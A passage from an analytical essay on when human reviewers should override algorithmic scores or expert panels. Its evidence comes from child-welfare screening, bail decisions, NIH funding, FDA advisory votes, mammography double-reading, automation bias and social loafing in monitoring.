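| Score of 11–15, and the correct score was the same or lower | about 30% |

Workers were about twice as likely to investigate a call when the displayed score was too low. If they had simply followed the screen, they would have treated the first two groups alike, and the last two groups alike. The results of the investigations support their judgement. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the others.

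Unlike the faulty calculation, staff could draw on the call itself, which might describe a child's present circumstances in detail, and on the county's records, which they could open directly. When the tool wrongly counted a family's past contact with child services as zero, a worker could still see the correct history. Staff also knew how to read the records, because they had made these decisions without a score before August 2016.

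The workers may never have noticed that the scores were wrong. They could have read the file, formed their own view and given the score limited weight. Working this way would still protect against *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the tool displayed no explanation or input values. Showing these might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the original records.

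Closing a high-scoring call was harder because it could require a supervisor's approval, but investigating a low-scoring one needed no approval. Even so, 34% of calls marked mandatory ended without an investigation. Staff corrected scores that were too high only in the top range, where the approval requirement could apply. Having to justify the decision to a supervisor may have prompted staff to look more closely, but the figures combine the decisions of staff and supervisors, so they can't show who caught the error.

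The study has two important limits. De-Arteaga and colleagues judged most of the overrides against the corrected score, which is itself only a prediction about the child. The fault also produced errors that a person with the right file could see, and noticing that the tool has missed a family's history is much easier than predicting from the correct history which family will harm a child.

More recent evidence from child protection suggests that staff can also improve decisions when the score is working properly. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 4,681 cases, in which some workers saw an algorithm's predictions while deciding which reports to investigate. Access to the tool reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21%. The workers investigated more of the high-risk children, but they did not follow the predictions mechanically, and notes of their discussions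 suggest that the tool drew their attention to other useful information. The trial shows that workers did better with the tool than without it, but the claim that they would also outperform the tool alone comes from calculations about what would have happened under automation.

### Who is better without help?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, the human saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. The results below are in *Hedges' g*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. A negative number means the combination did worse.

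| Human with AI, compared with | g |
|---|---|
| The human alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| Whichever was better alone, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The human alone, where the human was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI alone, where the AI was better than the human | −0.54 |

People with the final say improved on the AI's results when they were better than it at the task, and made them worse when they weren't. Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from one set of experiments, in which the AI was 73% accurate at both tasks. People classifying pictures of birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was worse than accepting every answer it gave.

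If the human's and the AI's errors were independent, at least one of them would be correct on 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews. A person who always knew whether to trust their own answer or the AI's would reach those figures. The people classifying birds came close, while those reading reviews fell 19 points short. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

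In both tasks, people and the AI judged the same picture or text, so the people had no additional records to consult. Experiments like these are a harsh test of overrides. They are closer to bail decisions by a judge who knows little beyond the score than to call screening in Allegheny County.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. Humans and AI together again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). On this evidence, more capable AI has not made people better at deciding when to overrule it. But only 171 of the results included the AI working alone, so the rest measure only whether adding AI helped the human. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage.

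Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only an association, but it suggests an alternative to having a person re-judge the whole case. A caseworker could check that the tool has the right records and that they are up to date, then let the tool weigh the verified facts.

### When an override adds information

An override adds information when the reviewer knows a fact that the score leaves out and that is strong enough to change the decision. Suppose a tool gives a defendant a 10% chance of misconduct and the court detains people above 30%. His odds of misconduct would have to rise from 1:9 to 3:7, so the fact the judge knows would have to be nearly four times as common among defendants who misbehave as among otherwise similar ones who don't. A credible threat to a witness might meet that standard, but an out-of-state address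 would not. If the tool had put his risk at 25%, a fact only 1.3 times as common would be enough, though the benefit of getting the decision right would also be smaller.

The fact also has to be one the tool hasn't already counted. In the bail study, both groups of judges were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release defendants who were on probation or parole than other defendants with the same risk score. That score already included probation or parole status, so the judges were probably counting it twice.

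A reviewer can spot an error in the tool's data without being a better forecaster than the tool. If a family's file shows five earlier reports and the tool has counted none, the score is unreliable. But the reviewer needs access to the original file, time to read it and enough practice to understand it. Staff who have only ever worked from scores may lack that practice, a concern De-Arteaga and colleagues raise about people hired after the tool arrived.

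When the data are correct, the case for letting someone override the tool depends on whether she predicts better than it does. In the bail study, past results distinguished the stronger judges, but years of experience did not. A judge who was one point worse than the tool in the first half of her cases was, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half. A court could give more discretion to judges with good records, but Angelova and colleagues couldn't reliably rank the 62 judges individually, even with an average of about 600 cases each, and most organisations will know even less about their own arbiters.

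A fact that repeatedly justifies overrides should eventually be added to the tool. Angelova and colleagues suggest adding the information that the stronger judges use. Once the tool counts a defendant's need for drug treatment, for example, a judge who overrides it for that reason alone is counting the need twice. She could still have good reason to override it because of facts too rare or too recent for the tool to include, such as a threat made that morning.

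## When a final decision-maker overrules an expert panel

A research director who passes over a panel's favourite applicant disagrees with several people who know the subject, whereas a bail judge who overrules a risk score disagrees with a formula. The most direct evidence on whether panels or final arbiters decide better comes from human panels like the director's, which ranked applicants or voted on drugs without seeing a model's score.

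This evidence applies only partly to panels that review automated assessments. The method still works, because anyone with a ranking, a list of departures from it and later outcomes can check whether the departures helped, regardless of whether people or software produced the ranking. The results apply less well. Members of a human panel can each form a view from the application itself, but members who have all seen the same model's score are more likely to share its mistakes, so their agreement gives an arbiter less reason to defer.

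### Fellowships funded out of order

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, awards postdoctoral fellowships in two stages. Outside scientists first score each application. Staff at one of NIH's 27 institutes and centres then read the full application, argue at a meeting for the proposals that best fit the institute's priorities, and send recommendations to its director, who makes the final decision or delegates it. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding* (Ginther and Heggeness, 2020) uses the records of 14,276 people who applied between 1996 and 2008 to compare the scores with the institutes' decisions to depart from them.

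The researchers didn't know how much money each institute had in each funding round, so they set its *pay line* by the number of awards it made. If an institute made ten awards, the ten applicants with the best scores were inside the pay line. Suppose it funded the applicants ranked 1 to 8, 11 and 14. It *skipped* numbers 9 and 10 and *reached* for numbers 11 and 14. The sample sizes in the paper imply that institutes reached for about 1,270 people, or one in seven of those they funded, and skipped about as many. Only one applicant in ten was in a round that an institute funded strictly in order of score.

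Ginther and Heggeness then looked at who later won independent NIH research grants, from four years after the fellowship application until 2015. They compared people of similar age, sex, race, degree, field and earlier training, and allowed for differences between institutes and funding rounds. The table shows the differences in percentage points.

| Comparison | Won any NIH research grant | Won an R01, the standard grant for independent research |
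|---|---|---|
| Reached, compared with skipped | −5.1 | −4.7 |
| Reached, compared with funded in order | −5.0 | −3.8 |
| Skipped, compared with funded in order | −5.1 | −2.5 (could be chance) |
| Reached, compared with unfunded and outside the pay line | +7.1 | +7.8 |
| Skipped, compared with unfunded and outside the pay line | +8.5 | +8.3 |

The first row is the direct test of discretion. The 5.1-point gap is sizeable, since only about 27% of all fellowship holders later won a research grant. If a fellowship helps a career, the gap also understates the difference in promise, because the reached group received fellowships and the skipped group didn't.

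Skipped applicants did worse than applicants funded in order, although both groups had good scores. Ginther and Heggeness attribute this gap to not receiving the fellowship, but staff may also have noticed a real weakness in the people they skipped. Even then, the institutes could have done better by following the scores if that weakness mattered less than the difference in scores that staff set aside.

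The main result is less secure than the paper's conclusion suggests. When Ginther and Heggeness matched applicants by a second method, the gap between reached and skipped applicants shrank to 3.5 points and could be due to chance. NIH's records might also list applicants who turned down a fellowship, perhaps for a faculty post, as skipped, which would make that group look stronger. The hiring study had a similar problem because its records didn't include job offers. Still, neither method gave any sign that reaching found better researchers.

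### Aims that later grants do not measure

Using later NIH grants as the measure of success favours the panel in one respect, because NIH awards those grants after peer review too. A fellowship panel with conventional tastes would look accurate if later panels shared them. Publications and citations are a partial check. Ginther and Heggeness cite work by Li and Agha that found more of both among proposals with better scores, but also work by Fang, Bowen and Casadevall that found scores had little predictive power among the top 20%. This evidence gives more support to a director who follows the broad ranking but ignores small differences near the top than to one who picks applicants from far down the list.

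A more serious objection is that the institutes may not have been trying to pick future grant winners. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, a companion study of the same fellowships, notes that each institute chooses fellows in light of its current research priorities. One institute publicly lists the balance of its portfolio and an applicant's other funding among its criteria. If it skips a strong applicant in a crowded field to fund a slightly weaker one in a neglected field, it has chosen to accept a lower chance of a later grant.

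Under that objection, the 5.1 points estimate what was lost by pursuing other aims, and the case for discretion depends on whether the institutes achieved those aims. The study's one relevant figure is that people the institutes reached for were 11.9 points less likely than comparable unfunded applicants to give up applying for NIH research grants altogether. Reaching can therefore keep someone in a field that an institute wants to build. But nobody recorded which aim each departure served, so the study can't show how often that was the aim.

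Ginther and Heggeness propose an experiment in which NIH would randomly divide its review panels into three groups. Staff could depart freely from the first group's scores. For the second group, they could depart from the scores only under written rules and would have to record each departure. In the third group, a lottery would choose among all proposals above a certain score.

A final decision-maker's discretion can widen or narrow racial disparities in funding. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* discusses a sample of research grants in which institutes funded an estimated 119 applications from white researchers ranked between the 35th and 59th percentiles, and none from Black researchers in that range. Black researchers submit only about 1.5% of applications, so an even-handed director might have funded about two, and the zero alone is weak evidence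 of bias. Because the numbers are so small, directors could also remove much of the disparity with a few discretionary awards. A panel cannot make this correction because it scores only its own share of applications and does not see the overall pattern.

### The FDA and its advisers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a drug. It can first ask an advisory committee to vote, but it doesn't have to follow the vote. Most committee members are outside experts, and some represent patients, consumers or industry. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) examined votes from 2008 to 2015 in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*. The FDA went against 22% of the 376 votes, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds*. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) reported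 that the FDA went against 36 of 298 votes (12%) on prescription drugs between 2010 and 2021, in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*.

The two studies seem to disagree about direction. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was less likely than its committees to approve a product. Daval and colleagues found that it more often approved a drug against advice than refused one. Much of the conflict comes from how long each team waited, since the earlier study allowed the FDA only a year to act. Daval and colleagues' figures for new drugs show how much this matters:

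| | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Not approved, despite a positive vote | 22 of 149 | 5 of 147 |
| Approved, despite a negative vote | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |

The totals fall because the second column leaves out votes that a committee later replaced with new ones. After a year, the FDA looks stricter than its advisers in 22 of the 30 cases where it departed from their advice. By November 2022 it looks more lenient in 20 of 25, because most of the decisions that had seemed stricter were only delayed.

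Both studies found that when the FDA disagreed with its advisers on safety measures, such as a new warning on a label, it usually did less than they wanted. RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation, quotes Zhang as saying that 13 of 27 safety votes ended in disagreement. In 12 of those, the FDA had not taken the recommended action within a year. Daval and colleagues, who followed the votes for longer, counted only 3 disagreements in 26 votes, and in all 3 the FDA declined to act.

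### Why a departure may not be a mistake

A committee votes on the evidence available that day, and new results may come in before the FDA decides. Among drugs the FDA eventually approved, the median wait after the vote was 700 days if the vote was negative and 74 days if it was positive. One committee advised the FDA to defer a new use of the cancer drug pembrolizumab until a trial had finished, and the FDA approved it once the results were available. Daval and colleagues count such approvals as departures from the committee's advice, although the agency did roughly what its advisers had asked. The FDA did override its committees on two other cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, which it approved without waiting for the trial results the committees wanted.

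Six drugs that received a negative vote later went back to a committee, which voted in favour of all six. Advisers might also have accepted many of the other drugs that were approved later, but drugs that return for a second vote are probably the more promising ones. Nobody knows, because the FDA usually approved drugs without asking the committee again. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the wider research, interprets this practice as an effort to protect the agency's reputation. The voting records are equally consistent with a wish to save time.

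The FDA sensibly went against divided committees more often than united ones. The best-known case of it going against a united committee is aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug it approved in 2021 after a nearly unanimous vote against the drug.

To learn whether the FDA's overrides were right, researchers would have to follow the drugs after approval and count withdrawals, serious new warnings and failed trials. Daval and colleagues did not follow the drugs past the approval decision. *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration Regarding Approval of Novel Therapeutic Agents* covers disputes among the agency's own staff from 2011 to 2015, but it does not include a check for later safety warnings either.

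The small number of cases would limit even a good follow-up study. If 10% of all new drugs later needed a serious warning, we would expect two among the 20 approved against advice, but four could easily occur by chance. A higher rate also wouldn't prove that the FDA was wrong, since patients with no other treatment may reasonably accept more risk. Nobody will learn how the five drugs the FDA refused despite a positive vote would have performed in ordinary use, which is the selective labels problem again.

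A high rate of agreement is just as hard to interpret. Daval and colleagues point out that the committees may persuade the FDA, that they may predict what it was going to do anyway, or that the FDA may organise a committee to favour the answer it wants. The FDA also chooses when to consult a committee, and consulting less often gives it fewer occasions to overrule one. An earlier study that Daval and colleagues cite found that the proportion of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021.

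### The case for a wider mandate

The best argument for letting one official overrule a panel is that she has to answer a question the panel didn't consider. A panel of kidney specialists can judge which of ten proposals is the best science, but not whether the applicant already has enough money from elsewhere or whether the agency has funded three similar projects through other panels. The official can pass over the top proposal for either of these reasons without disagreeing with the panel.

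She can also compare panels with each other. Suppose two panels rank ten proposals each, and there is money for six. If one panel received five excellent proposals and the other received only one, the agency should fund five from the first and one from the second, rather than three from each. Only someone who sees both lists can do this, but she is probably an expert in at most one of the fields. If NIH staff had been skilled at correcting for harsh and lenient panels, the fellows they chose from lower in the rankings should have done at least as well as the applicants they skipped.

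Some trade-offs lie outside any one panel's expertise. In the US, a company can sometimes sell a drug on early evidence, on condition that it later confirms the benefit. A committee voted to keep two such uses of the cancer drug atezolizumab, but the FDA asked for their withdrawal. A committee considering one drug may think mainly of the patients who want it. The FDA also has to consider whether other companies will take the condition seriously if there are no consequences when a benefit goes unconfirmed. Daval and colleagues do not report the FDA's reasons, but this concern would justify overruling advisers even if they had judged the medical evidence well.

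Finally, a panel of outside scientists has no authority from voters to decide what public money is for. NIH's original system reflected this by giving the final decision, in 1948, to institute directors, who did not have to follow the scientists' recommendations. Ginther and Heggeness, citing a history of peer review, quote a defender of that approach who held that panels do not relieve a government manager of "full responsibility for the decision to fund or reject a proposal".

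These arguments don't hold when the official only repeats the panel's work. If she overrules it on scientific merit, she has to be right more often than its majority on the cases she changes, and a public mandate doesn't make her a better judge of an experiment. Her wider view may also lead her to consider things that should not count. *Negotiating science funding* (Medeuov, Rodionova and colleagues, 2025) examines 4,488 applications to a 2017 competition in Kazakhstan, where anonymous experts scored the proposals and panels of local science managers then made the final decisions. The experts' scores explained little of who succeeded, and the most important factor was how close an applicant's organisation was to the people deciding.

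### The American dispute over peer review

Americans are now arguing about how far a public mandate should reach into individual grants. In August 2025, President Trump issued an executive order on federal grantmaking that let agencies use peer review as advice but told them not to defer to it routinely or treat it as "de facto binding", the American Institute of Physics reported. Previously, career officials had made most final decisions, and only one of NIH's institute directors was a political appointee. A week after the order, NIH's director told the institutes not to rely on merit rankings when drawing up final funding plans, according to KFF Health News' *Changes at NIH Give Political Appointees Greater Power To Fund or Block Research*.

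In May 2026, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed a rule to apply the order across the government. A senior political appointee would review every discretionary award before an agency issued it, and each award would have to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities", as Mondaq's *OMB Proposes Major Overhaul Of Uniform Guidance* (2026) explains. OMB wanted the rule to take effect on 1 October. In September, Congress passed a temporary funding law that stops OMB from finalising the rule, or anything substantially similar, through 11 December 2026, according to Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026).

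The rule was still on hold in mid-November, when Federal News Network published *Congress needs to decide whether it'll continue to block the administration's planned rules* (2026). Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) reports that the White House had also considered a separate order on NIH awards but seemed to have dropped it after both parties opposed it. Meanwhile, Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026) reports complaints from more than 100 organisations that the Education Department and the National Science Foundation have proposed rules that mirror OMB's.

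Supporters appeal to accountability. OMB says that past awards have not always served the public or the purposes Congress authorised, wasting money and undermining trust in government, according to Mondaq's *Proposed 2 C.F.R. Part 200 Changes* (2026). According to the executive order, the existing process funds too much unfocused research of little social value. NIH says that peer review remains the cornerstone of its decisions and that relying less on rankings will make those decisions more strategic. Even some critics accept that directors have always had this power. Harold Varmus, who led NIH under President Clinton, told KFF Health News that the director's memo was not very disturbing given usual practice, but that he worried about what it might mean under the current administration.

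Opponents object mainly to who would hold the power and how often they would use it. The Science Coalition (2025), which represents research universities, warns that political control would endanger future discoveries and that the extra reviews would slow down a system that handles very many applications. Senate Democrats argue that the rule exceeds OMB's legal authority, according to National Law Review's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements* (2026). NIH staff told KFF Health News that they now search applications for phrases likely to attract scrutiny. One had asked for "climate change" to be removed from the background section of a proposal on heat and kidney disease, an edit that changes neither the science nor the policy it serves.

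The fellowship study covers career staff, who presumably knew more science than most political appointees would. They still did not find better researchers when they overruled the expert panel, so the study does not support the claim that appointees will improve scientific quality by deferring less to panels. It does not address whether an elected government may decide what research is for.

But a government can act on that second claim before any panel meets. If it wants more research on kidney disease, it can increase the field's budget, invite proposals and let the panel rank them. Reviewing each award afterwards helps only when a proposal conflicts with public priorities in a way that nobody could have anticipated in the invitation. Such cases exist, but they are a better argument for occasional, documented exceptions than for a political review of every grant. At NIH, exceptions to the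 ranking have affected fewer than 5% of grants, according to a former head of its review centre, though the share was clearly higher for fellowships.

Frequent overrides may also damage the panels. NIH reviewers receive about $200 for 100 hours of work, so the agency depends on their belief that the work matters. Mollie Manier, a scientist at NIH's review centre, told KFF Health News that more people were declining to serve, some in protest and some because NIH had frozen their own grants. NIH says it has no evidence that recruitment has become harder. If Manier is right, an official who often overrides the panels will gradually receive less reliable scores from them, which will give the official more reason to think that ignoring the scores was right.

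## How one reviewer's judgement affects the next

NIH's reviewers may take less care if they expect an official to ignore their scores. Earlier reviewers can also influence later ones, which can undo much of the benefit of adding a tier of review.

Suppose a first tier decides 10% of cases wrongly. A checker who works independently and misses 20% of those errors leaves 2% of cases wrong. If she instead copies the first decision half the time, she misses every error in the copied half and 20% of the errors in the other half, or 60% overall, so 6% of cases remain wrong. Adding a second checker leaves 0.4% of cases wrong if both work independently, and 3.6% if each copies the previous decision half the time. Adding a third checker who also copies half the time would still leave 2.2% wrong, which is more than a single independent checker leaves.

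In general, if a checker copies with probability *c* and otherwise misses a share *m* of errors, the share she lets through is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*.

Checkers can also miss the same errors without copying each other. Suppose one error in five involves a case that looks normal to everyone, and any careful checker catches the rest.

| How the checkers work | Wrong after the first tier | After one checker | After two checkers |
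|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, each missing 20% of errors | 10% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Copying the earlier decision half the time | 10% | 6% | 3.6% |
| Carefully, but all missing the same 20% of errors | 10% | 2% | 2% |

The first checker has the same record in the top and bottom rows, so a manager can't use that record to decide whether a second checker is worth paying for. The two kinds of dependence also need different remedies. Hiding the earlier decision prevents copying, but it doesn't help the next reviewer find a cancer that doesn't show on a mammogram. For that, the reviewer needs new information, such as an ultrasound scan.

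These figures leave out the errors that reviewers introduce by reversing correct decisions, some of which copying prevents. The independent checker in the example corrects 8 errors in every 100 cases. If she also reverses more than 8 of the 90 correct decisions, the process makes more errors than it would if she copied everything.

### What a second reader does with the first reader's marks

A study of mammogram readers in Strasbourg, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), shows how closely second opinions can follow first ones. Four radiologists gave second readings for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was either one of five other radiologists or a commercial AI tool, chosen at random. The second reader saw boxes around the areas the first had marked as suspicious, could accept, dismiss or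 add to them, and made the final decision. The researchers counted each breast separately, which gave 1,760 second readings.

| The breast, and what the first reader did | Second reader flagged it |
|---|---|
| Cancer, flagged | 303 of 316 (96%) |
| Cancer, missed | 20 of 52 (38%) |
| Healthy, flagged | 201 of 394 (51%) |
| Healthy, cleared | 55 of 998 (6%) |

Second readers missed 4% of the cancers the first reader had flagged and 62% of those the first reader had missed. Altogether, they corrected 213 (48%) of the first readers' 446 errors and introduced 68 new ones.

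Some of this dependence would exist even if the second readers had never seen the boxes. A cancer that one radiologist misses is often small or faint, and a harmless lump that looks like cancer to one may well look like cancer to another. The boxes could add to the dependence by drawing attention to some areas and away from others. Every second reader saw them, so the study can't show how much each cause contributed.

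With the accuracy of the first reading held constant, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first as when a radiologist had. Sossavi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that radiologists scrutinised the AI more closely, but the AI's mistakes may also have been easier to spot. Many of its false alarms were on large, harmless calcium deposits. Second readers dismissed 63% of these, but only 21% of its false alarms on harmless masses.

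Knowing whether the first reader was a radiologist or the AI seemed to help second readers, who corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew and 13.6% when they didn't. According to the paper's abstract, the improvement came from learning that the first reader was the AI, but the result appears to cover both kinds of first reader.

Second readers dismissed 13 correct flags from the AI and none from a radiologist. In six of those cases they didn't know the flag came from the AI, so bias against software can't fully explain the difference. The AI also wrongly flagged more healthy breasts, clearing only 71.5% of them compared with 84.5% for the radiologists. A reader who has just dismissed one incorrect flag on a woman's images may be quicker to dismiss the next, even when it marks a cancer.

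The extra corrections did not make up for the AI's extra false alarms. Final accuracy was 80.8% when the AI went first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. These rates would differ in ordinary screening, where far fewer women have cancer and readers may be less vigilant. The tool's maker, Hera-MI, employed at least one co-author.

### Trusting a machine that is failing

The Strasbourg readers had good reason to question the AI, because the researchers had given them a page on its performance and common mistakes. Automation bias may be stronger when people believe a machine is nearly always right.

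Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with heart sounds. The 48 participants, described in the paper as physicians, included 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The researchers said the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, but they had edited its answers to get steadily worse. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, as a further clue that something was wrong.

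Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They did worse than the AI would have done alone in the first block, then better than the AI in the later blocks, though still worse than people did without it.

That last comparison comes from half of the participants, who classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer and could then change their minds. The accuracy of their initial classifications did not fall significantly over the four blocks, so neither tiredness nor harder recordings can easily explain the decline.

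Psychologists call this kind of requirement *cognitive forcing*. It is meant to make people think for themselves before they see advice, but it didn't work here. In the last block, participants who committed to an answer first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer at the start.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

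This kind of failure is hard to notice because a disagreement with a machine doesn't show who is wrong. A doctor who is right 80% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the AI's, will disagree with a 90% accurate AI on 26% of recordings and with a 50% accurate one on half of them. In a block of ten, her disagreements would rise from two or three to five, and she might blame harder recordings or her own ear. Participants do seem to have blamed themselves. Their confidence before seeing the AI's answer fell even though their accuracy didn't. But the same doctor would disagree with the AI on eight of the last ten recordings, so having too few disagreements to notice is a poor explanation for what happened in that block.

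A real malfunction would probably be subtler than a fall to zero, and so harder to notice. But a real doctor would also have the patient in front of her, and might catch the mistake from the patient's other symptoms.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a mammography experiment in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

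People also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice* and found that when an AI correctly contradicted people's own judgement, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. The hybrid confirmation tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. Unlike the participants in the heart-sound study, the tree's first human can't revise her answer after seeing the AI's.

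### Teachers and harsh grades

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether teachers correct a grade less when told it came from an AI. Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece saw one piece of student work with five answers, a list showing which answers were right, and a grade of 5 out of 10. Some saw work with four right answers, for which the fair grade was 8, so the 5 was too harsh. The others saw work with only one right answer, for which the fair grade was 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The researchers told a random half of the teachers that a colleague had given the grade and the other half that an AI had. The teachers then gave their own grades, and the table shows how far these were, on average, from the fair grade.

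| The suggested grade | From a colleague | From an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

After adjustment for differences between the teachers, harsh grades ended up 0.30 points further from the fair grade under the AI label than under the colleague label, a 22% larger gap. The label made no significant difference for lenient grades, but that estimate is imprecise and doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades.

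The suggested grade was always three points off. Whichever label the teachers saw, their final grades were still between 1.4 and 1.9 points off, even with the right answer in front of them. The label accounts for only a small part of the remaining error. Since every teacher saw a suggested grade, the study can't show how much the suggestion itself mattered. Some teachers may have been giving credit for effort.

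The teachers corrected harsh grades less when the grades were labelled as an AI's than when the same grades came from a colleague. But they still ended closer to the fair grade when the AI had been too harsh than when it had been too lenient, so the study also does not show that people generally let harsh machine decisions stand.

Goulas and colleagues' data cast doubt on their suggestion that teachers left harsh AI grades alone because they thought the AI was competent. Teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague whether the grade was harsh or lenient, although the difference was smaller for harsh grades. They also gave these ratings after choosing their own grades, so some may have been justifying their choice.

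The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology. The differences between groups were uncertain, but they do not suggest that people who are familiar with technology are better at checking it.

### When somebody else is checking too

A reviewer who never sees anyone else's verdict may still put in less effort because she knows another person is checking the same decision. Psychologists call this *social loafing*.

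*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, describes an early study in which Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) compared how well two-person crews and people working alone monitored an automated system. The study measured *errors of omission*, where people fail to respond to a problem because the automation hasn't reported it, and *errors of commission*, where they follow an incorrect instruction from it. The crews made no fewer errors of either kind. But the study didn't measure how carefully each person monitored the system, so it couldn't show that loafing was the reason.

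Cymek and colleagues measured the checking directly. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, spent 48 minutes in a simulated control room for a chemical plant. While doing two other tasks, they monitored an automated system's reports on 144 reactions. To check a report, they had to click on two readings. Some participants believed they alone were responsible for this task. Others worked alongside a partner they couldn't see or talk to, and knew that the researchers would judge only the pair's combined performance.

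| | Reports fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| Person working alone | 112 |
| Person with a partner | 85 |
| Either member of a pair | 125 |

Two people who each checked as often as those working alone, and who skipped reports at random, would have covered about 137 reports between them. The actual pairs covered 125, compared with 112 for people working alone. Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing cancelled the whole benefit of the second person, because the difference between 125 and 112 could be due to chance. But with so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. The averages suggest that loafing removed about half of the possible gain.

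People with partners did not report feeling less motivated or less responsible for doing well, so asking reviewers whether they are trying hard may not reveal that they are checking less. The difference also grew during the session, as people working alone checked slightly more and people with partners checked slightly less.

The automation never failed in that experiment, but it did in the two experiments of *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). People who shared the task each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, so even a pair's combined performance was no better than one person's. But when the members of a pair expected feedback on their individual performance, they checked about as carefully as people working alone, and so found more failures as a team.

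Whether a 25% drop cancels the benefit of a second person depends on what share of failures one person would catch alone. If that share is 89%, two people who each catch a quarter fewer will still catch about 89% between them, assuming their misses are independent. If it is 50%, the pair will catch 61%. Loafing is therefore most likely to make a second person useless on tasks that one careful person can do well.

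When two readers check a mammogram for cancer, they usually work one after the other. Cymek (2024) imitated this in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* by having participants search images for rare targets. In each of two experiments, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs.

In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see the first one's marks. Neither inspector reduced their effort, and the pairs found more targets than people working alone but raised more false alarms. In the second experiment, the second inspector could see the marks. This inspector spent less time searching than the first but found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. The pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

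These results suggest that showing a second reader the first reader's marks saves time and reduces false alarms, and may only slightly increase missed targets. Cymek also describes an earlier comparison of the two methods in real mammography, where blind reading found slightly more cancers but again produced slightly more false alarms. Screening services that choose blind reading therefore gain a little sensitivity but give their arbiters more work.

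In another experiment that Cymek describes, people checked a document for errors after somebody else had already checked it. They spent less time and missed more errors when the first person had been very reliable, but not when the first person had been less reliable. Checking less carefully after a reliable colleague is reasonable when time is short, because there are fewer errors left to find. But a service that always puts its best reader first may get a less careful second reading as a result.

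Adding people to a team can make it less reliable. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey cite a calculation by Sagan that assumes each new member makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Under that assumption, teams of two or three still outperform one person, but larger teams eventually do worse than someone working alone.

### Panels of AI models

Organisations could try to avoid these problems with a panel of AI models that never see each other's answers. The models would not copy each other, but they may have learned from similar data, so they could make the same mistakes.

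*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, reviewed the same manuscripts that the journals' reviewers had seen. The researchers split the reviews into 2,960 criticisms, and 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each was correct, significant and well supported.

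The AI reviewers were good individually. GPT-5.2 met all three standards with 60.0% of its criticisms, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. But the AI reviewers repeated each other much more than the humans did. The overlap was 21.0% between two AI reviewers and 3.1% between two humans.

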